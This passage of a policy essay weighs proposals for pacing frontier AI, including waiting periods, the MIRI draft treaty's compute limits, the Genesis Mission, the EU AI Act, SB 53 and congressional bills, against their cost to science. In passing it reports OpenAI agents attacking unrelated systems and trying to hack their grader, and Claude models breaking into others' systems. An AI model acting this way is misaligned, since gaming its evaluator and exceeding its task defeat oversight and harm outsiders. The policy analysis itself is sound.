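2. Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would publish the safety work, so they would gain little by disguising other research as safety.
3. A rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research.
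4. A cap on each company's contribution to existential risk, such as 1% a month, with outside experts making the estimates.

The first two would give customers a larger share than the 45% they get at full speed in Gan's scenario. Scientists could therefore use existing models more but would wait longer for better ones.

The August post described the fourth option as the ideal, if governments could run it well, while admitting that a risk of 1% a month is enormous. (American regulators allow aircraft a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.) By the end of November, Westover (2026) had argued against relying on such assessments, on the same site, in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. His reasons are that nobody yet knows how to show that a model capable of great harm is safe, and that companies would press the assessors to approve it.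 He compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The lack of a way to show safety is a serious problem for any ceiling on risk, including Gan's, because a regulator can't enforce the ceiling if it can't measure the risk.

Amodei called for pacing AI development in September. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up AI research. He was also worried by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The evaluators need not slow anything down, which fits the argument in *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) that some policies reduce risk with little effect on innovation.

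On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation that includes a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to build its successors. Other people could use the model in the meantime, so a cancer researcher would have to wait only for later models. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself.

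The next day, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated how much time these measures would gain. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) had already estimated this for a stricter rule, limiting companies to using 15% of their computing power to make models more capable. The last column below applies the break-even calculation, assuming that AI could prevent all deaths and that every benefit would be delayed by the same amount.

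| Measure | Estimated delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing one large training run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days | under 0.01 points |
| 14-day waiting period | 4 weeks | 0.06 points |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 3.5 to 5 months | 0.2 to 0.3 points |
| 15% cap on capability research | about a year | 0.76 points |

The figures for the waiting periods estimate how long they would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland expects the waiting periods to delay the full automation of AI research by only about half as long. All these figures come from the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model and are very uncertain. Still, the smaller measures would harm patients so little that the stronger objection is that they achieve too little. Larsen and Dean call even a year's delay "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI from taking over,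 and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead.

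People also disagree about whether a long pause would ever end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous forum writer wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, which a pause would probably destroy. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) writes that a society is unlikely to forget a technology that could do it so much good. She considers too little restraint far more dangerous than too much.

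Nuclear power shows that a pause in developing a technology can last for decades without being permanent. American regulators approved no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012, when they approved some again. A 34-year delay in advanced computing would make little difference to humanity's long-term future, but most people who are seriously ill today would not live to benefit from the research it made possible.

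Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting Amodei set the pace. He agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could protect its lead. That is a good reason not to leave the pace to voluntary commitments, and Amodei partly accepts it in his November plan, which would let the government block dangerous models and let a public agency make the waiting period much longer than he suggests.

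## How laws and proposed rules set the balance

In December 2026 the US government was paying scientists to use more AI, California and the European Union were requiring developers to report on its dangers, and more than 50,000 people had signed a call to prohibit its most powerful form. How much each rule hinders science depends largely on what triggers it. Some rules apply to any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing, while others depend on the model's purpose or the size of the company that built it.

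### A prohibition without a threshold

The *Statement on Superintelligence* of 22 October 2025 has no legal force. Its signers include five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. They would prohibit only superintelligence, so science would lose any discoveries superintelligence could have made before the prohibition ended.

To enforce the prohibition, officials would have to know which training runs might produce superintelligence, and nobody can tell in advance. The definition also varies. The preamble describes AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), says "most". A model that beat every mathematician and programmer but couldn't plan a cell experiment might meet the press release's definition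 years before the preamble's.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, says in the press release that this is a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban "in the usual sense." That understates the demand, because the signers also require strong public buy-in. Developers could prove a system safe and still have to wait because people didn't want it.

A poll published with the statement found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The 64% figure is better evidence, because the 95% may include people who were undecided or wanted something milder.

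### A treaty with numbers

In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, worked out what a prohibition might look like. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, provide a full draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that sets limits on training compute:

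- Up to 10²² operations, anyone could train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would have to submit their code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10²⁴, the treaty would ban training.
- Developers could train existing models further, but only with up to 10²³ operations.

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, need about a week to perform 10²² operations. Any larger group of AI chips would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could enter. Scher and colleagues say this requirement would cover every supercomputer. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second can perform 10²⁴ in less than 12 days. A climate simulation of that size would remain legal because it doesn't train a model, but inspectors would need a way to check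 that it was a climate simulation.

Under the draft, governments would also prevent research into much better ways to train general-purpose AI, or into ways to train it on scattered computers that inspectors can't find. They would restrict work on better AI chips too. Nobody could fund, teach or publish research that the coalition had prohibited. The draft encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling. The coalition's technical body could even exempt medical models from the 10²⁴ limit, but the United States or China could veto any exemption.

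The chip restrictions could affect scientists who don't work on AI. Many supercomputers run simulations on the same kinds of chip that companies use to train AI models, so climate scientists and physicists would also stop getting faster chips.

### Why restrict research as well as computing?

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think a limit on computing would fail without such restrictions. Each year, better algorithms have cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability to about a third of what they were. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in just over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. A single discovery could bring that date forward. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years'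 progress. To keep the limit working, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible.

The argument that a limit on computing can't last by itself is convincing, but it is less clear that governments could stop the research. The draft relies on whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and checks on where they work. The leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Since 1946, the United States has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it. That is a real precedent, but using a better algorithm doesn't require a scarce material like uranium. The draft faces the same difficulty as Joy's proposal for relinquishment, although it is much narrower.

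Such monitoring could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept this but reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They also accept that the treaty would mean giving up some benefits of AI, possibly for decades. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

The draft treaty restricts how people create models but leaves them free to use existing ones, and that exemption is now out of date. It made sense in August 2025, when existing models didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. The four researchers wrote that once a model could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. Automated AI research is also one of the worries behind Amodei's call for pacing. A treaty signed now might therefore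 have to restrict the use of some of the models that produced the autumn's proofs, which would hold back science more than the original draft would.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump signed the main American measure to promote AI in science on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. It directs the Department of Energy to combine the government's supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train models for particular sciences, and create AI agents that test hypotheses and "automate research workflows". The department also had to review which national laboratories could let AI direct robotic experiments.

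Within ten years, the department wants American research to be twice as productive and to have twice the impact, as McKenzie (2025) reported at the launch. That requires growth of about 7% a year, but the order doesn't define productivity. Counting papers would be a poor measure, since scientists who use AI already publish about three times as many as others. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants the department to cut its list of 26 challenges and set goals that people can check. It cites the nuclear power challenge, which aims to halve the time needed to build reactors and cut their operating costs by more than half.

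The order provided no new money. In its first awards, the department spent $320 million on the platform and then offered $294 million to research teams, mostly from existing budgets, according to IFP. By July 2026 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reports that the agencies chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. By October the number of projects had reached 297, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

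(The last two words of that title do not mean what the signers of the statement mean by superintelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that a presidential order of 29 September tells federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence".)

The gain to science depends on where the money comes from. Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) reports that critics find the administration's goals hard to reconcile with its cuts to science agencies. In Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), Darío Gil, who runs the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. IFP advises the department to keep paying for other work, because some fields lack the data that AI needs and because small, early projects can become very important later. For example, Brookhaven, one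 of the department's own laboratories, started the collection of protein structures used to train AlphaFold.

The order does not mention researchers whose work the agents might take over. It offers fellowships and training, and Gil wants 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026). But if scientists become twice as productive, a government could get twice as much science or pay for half as many scientists. The order requires annual reports to cover publications and student participation, but not jobs. It also does not mention the danger that agents might act against people's intentions. Its security rules cover vetting users and protecting data.

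Governments can also promote science by giving researchers access to computers. Since January 2024, the US National Science Foundation has run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing time and access to models. Governments can run such programmes while strictly limiting the largest models, because most university projects use far less computing than a company's leading model. The programmes also let researchers pursue questions that no company would pay for.

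### Conditions in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act lets companies train models of any size but gives the developers of the largest ones extra duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The Commission can also apply the duties to a smaller model if it judges the model to be equally powerful.

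The Act exempts models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research, such as a university's protein model. It still covers general-purpose models that scientists use every day, because their developers also sell them for other purposes. The developers are responsible for complying, so a chemist who asks such a model for advice has little extra to do.

The exemption ends when a research tool becomes a product. Software that reads mammograms is generally a high-risk system under the Act, however little computing it used, because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The duties for such devices had not yet taken effect in December 2026. These rules are meant to prevent harms such as a missed tumour, which the software can cause even though it can't replace humanity.

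California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning, and covers only models that learn from broad data and can do many kinds of task. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

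California's law lets anyone train or release a model without the state's permission, so it does little to hinder science or to stop a developer that reports a danger and carries on. It also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others.

### Which scientific models would the limits catch?

DeepMind trained the 2020 version of AlphaFold on 128 processor cores for about 11 days. At full speed they would have performed about 7.5 × 10²¹ operations, but chips rarely manage half their full speed in training, so the real figure was probably about 3 × 10²¹. (Aguirre's comparison with GPT-4 implies an even lower one.)

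ESM3, a model that can design new proteins, has 98 billion adjustable values and was trained on 1.8 trillion pieces of protein data. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives an estimate of 1.06 × 10²⁴ training operations, close to the 1.07 × 10²⁴ that its developer, EvolutionaryScale, reported. Evo 2, a DNA model that can help predict whether a mutation in a breast cancer gene is harmful, has 40 billion adjustable values and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which gives 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations by the same formula.

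| Model | Training compute | Draft treaty | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold (2020) | 3 × 10²¹ | No limit | Not covered | Not covered |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | about 4 × 10²² | Needs approval | Not covered | Not covered |
| ESM3 | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Ban, unless exempt | Not covered | Not covered |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Ban, unless exempt | Not covered | Not covered |
| DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose model | 4 × 10²⁴ | Ban | Basic duties | Not covered |
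| A general-purpose model at 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | Ban | Systemic-risk duties | Not covered |
| A general-purpose model at 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | Ban | Systemic-risk duties | Covered |

Only the draft treaty would have stopped any of these scientific models. ESM3 would have stayed within the treaty's limit with 7% less computing, but Evo 2 would have had to cut its computing by more than half. Developers could still improve the existing versions, using at most 10²³ operations, a tenth of what ESM3 originally took.

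How much the treaty would hinder biology therefore depends heavily on its exemptions. If the technical body approved models like Evo 2 within weeks, biologists would lose little. But a company could train a general-purpose model on scientific papers and call it a biology tool, so inspectors would have good reason to be slow and suspicious.

The EU and California laws do not cover ESM3 and Evo 2, mainly because of what the models do. The Commission's guidelines treat two things as rough signs that a model is general-purpose: training that used more than 10²³ operations, and the ability to produce language, images or video. ESM3 and Evo 2 are well above the computing threshold, but they produce proteins and DNA sequences. Both would probably remain outside the two laws even if their developers used a hundred times as much computing.

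Lighter rules for a model that knows only DNA make sense if the danger is replacement, since it can't run a company or a government, but less sense if the danger is an engineered virus. A single threshold can't cover both dangers, because a biological model may be dangerous at a size where a chatbot is harmless. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. ESM3 was trained with more than ten times that lower number. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before the release of Evo 2, whose developers had chosen to leave viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data.

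### Capable models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he adds that public estimates of the company's training compute have usually been too high and that better algorithms have driven most of the recent progress.

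If California counts operations the same way, most of those models fall outside SB 53. Anthropic would still have to publish a safety plan if even one of its models were above the threshold, but it wouldn't have to publish reports on the models below it. The state could get less information about a highly capable model than about a less capable one that took more computing to train. Europe's lower threshold would cover any of these models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, though Kaplan doesn't say how many there are.

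This is strong evidence that a threshold of 10²⁶ is now too high to identify the most capable models. It also supports the claim by Scher and colleagues that a fixed limit on computing weakens as algorithms improve. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027. The state could lower its threshold by a factor of about 40 before it reached the amount of computing used to train Evo 2. If the threshold fell further, the law's test of generality would probably exempt specialised models.

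Training compute is still useful for deciding who must notify the government in advance. Regulators could use a model's abilities instead, but nobody can reliably measure those until the model exists, and by then it may already be dangerous inside the company. Tests of the finished model are a better basis for deciding whether to release it.

A third option is to regulate companies by their size. That would cover Anthropic no matter how efficiently it trained its models, and would exempt universities. But it could miss a small company with an unusually good algorithm. Kaplan also says that computing remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A limit on a company's total computing for research, as in some of the pacing proposals, could therefore work when a limit on each training run does not.

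### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An audit need not delay research, but a company that fails one breaks a voluntary commitment rather than a law.

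Three proposals in Congress are more demanding. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
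| Main control | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Government must approve a model before release | Models must meet government standards before internal or outside use |
| Power to limit the pace | No | No | Yes |
| Status on 4 December 2026 | Revised bill | New bill | Discussion draft |

Of these measures, only the SAFE AI Act would let the regulator make companies limit how fast their models' abilities grow. It comes closest to the adjustable speed limits that economists have modelled. The regulator could also demand "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. The Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, as when Claude models broke into other people's systems.

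But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, companies go from automated programming to AI that outperforms top experts in the same 18 months. The delay is less serious because the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost at once.

None of the three is law, and their prospects are uncertain. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Members will have to reintroduce any bill that the current Congress doesn't pass before it ends on 3 January. The original FRONTIER Act, which aimed to replace differing state rules with national ones, had a Republican sponsor (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill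 to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), but he had not formally joined the revised version. Only the SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors outlined on 19 November, has support from both parties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Adam Schiff, the senator behind the MONITOR Act, accepts that AI offers "great opportunity for scientific advancement" but argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that people are losing control of AI agents. The bills would probably hinder science mainly by making researchers wait longer for new general-purpose models. But research can also suffer without a law, as it did when the government's sudden restrictions led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise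 the administration's existing approach to releases. If so, a clear procedure with published deadlines might disrupt research less than the current improvised one.

### Who protects jobs?

Almost none of these measures deals with the displacement of workers. The preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* lists "human economic obsolescence" among its concerns, but the signers would prohibit only superintelligence, and employers can cut jobs with much weaker AI. Scher and colleagues mention mass unemployment as another harm that a halt could prevent, and suggest that world leaders could make solving it a condition for ending the halt. Their treaty would slow displacement by freezing the abilities of general-purpose AI. But companies could keep installing the models they already had, and the treaty would not help the workers those models replaced.

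The EU's AI Act regulates software that employers use to hire, monitor or dismiss people. An employer who used AI to choose which ten clerks to dismiss would have to follow its rules, but one who decided to replace the whole department with an AI agent would not. SB 53 protects workers at AI companies who report dangers, but it doesn't protect people who lose their jobs to AI. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues lists no measures on jobs in any of the three congressional proposals.

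The few American measures aimed at displacement are mostly meant to count it. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies to say on their layoff notices whether automation was a cause. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed that large companies report to the Department of Labor any layoffs caused by AI. Such records would help economists, who have struggled to separate AI from other reasons for the slump in hiring young workers. But the records depend on companies answering honestly, and they would not include companies that stop hiring without laying anyone off.

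This gap is partly reasonable, because governments can help displaced workers through taxes, unemployment insurance and retraining without regulating AI models. But a country could adopt every safety measure described here and still have no plan for people who lose their jobs.

### When one country acts alone

If one country restricts AI research by itself, it loses some science and remains exposed to other countries' AI. It would still benefit from medicines discovered abroad, though patients might get them later. Its safety gain would also be temporary. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, while the AI Futures Project estimates about a year. Even if the United States and China both stopped, Scher and colleagues expect that another country would reach the frontier within a couple of years unless the coalition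 enforced the treaty everywhere.

Rules about selling AI are easier for one government to apply without help from others. A developer in any country must follow the EU's rules if it sells a model in Europe, and most developers want European customers. But those rules are a poor way to control a model that a company in California keeps for its own research. The SAFE AI Act would cover that case in the United States by requiring tests before internal use.

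Displacement is also easier to handle at the national level, since a government can support its own workers whatever other countries do. Companies can move digital work abroad to escape a tax, but they can't move hospital cleaning or most building work.

Promoting AI also affects other countries. The Genesis order describes a "race for global technology dominance", but published discoveries help everyone, including rivals. In Gan's model of the race, faster American research on general-purpose AI would speed up China's progress too. Specialised scientific models would spread their benefits with much less risk of this.

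A joint pause solves the problem of rivals only as long as each country can detect cheating in time to respond. In Gan's example, cooperation lasts 19 months, or about 25 if both countries also commit to safety research that the other can verify. If monitoring costs twice as much as he assumes, they never have enough reason to cooperate. Cooperation is also harder when the countries are evenly matched. A follower six months behind would catch up during a pause in only 4.4 months, instead of 12, if it had as much computing power as the leader.

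Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. Their treaty would restrict research on better chips, which would slow the growth in computing power, though factories could still produce more of the existing chips. In Gan's model, that growth makes cheating easier. The research restriction is therefore one of the parts of the treaty most likely to make a long pause last, but it would also deprive climate scientists and physicists of faster computers.
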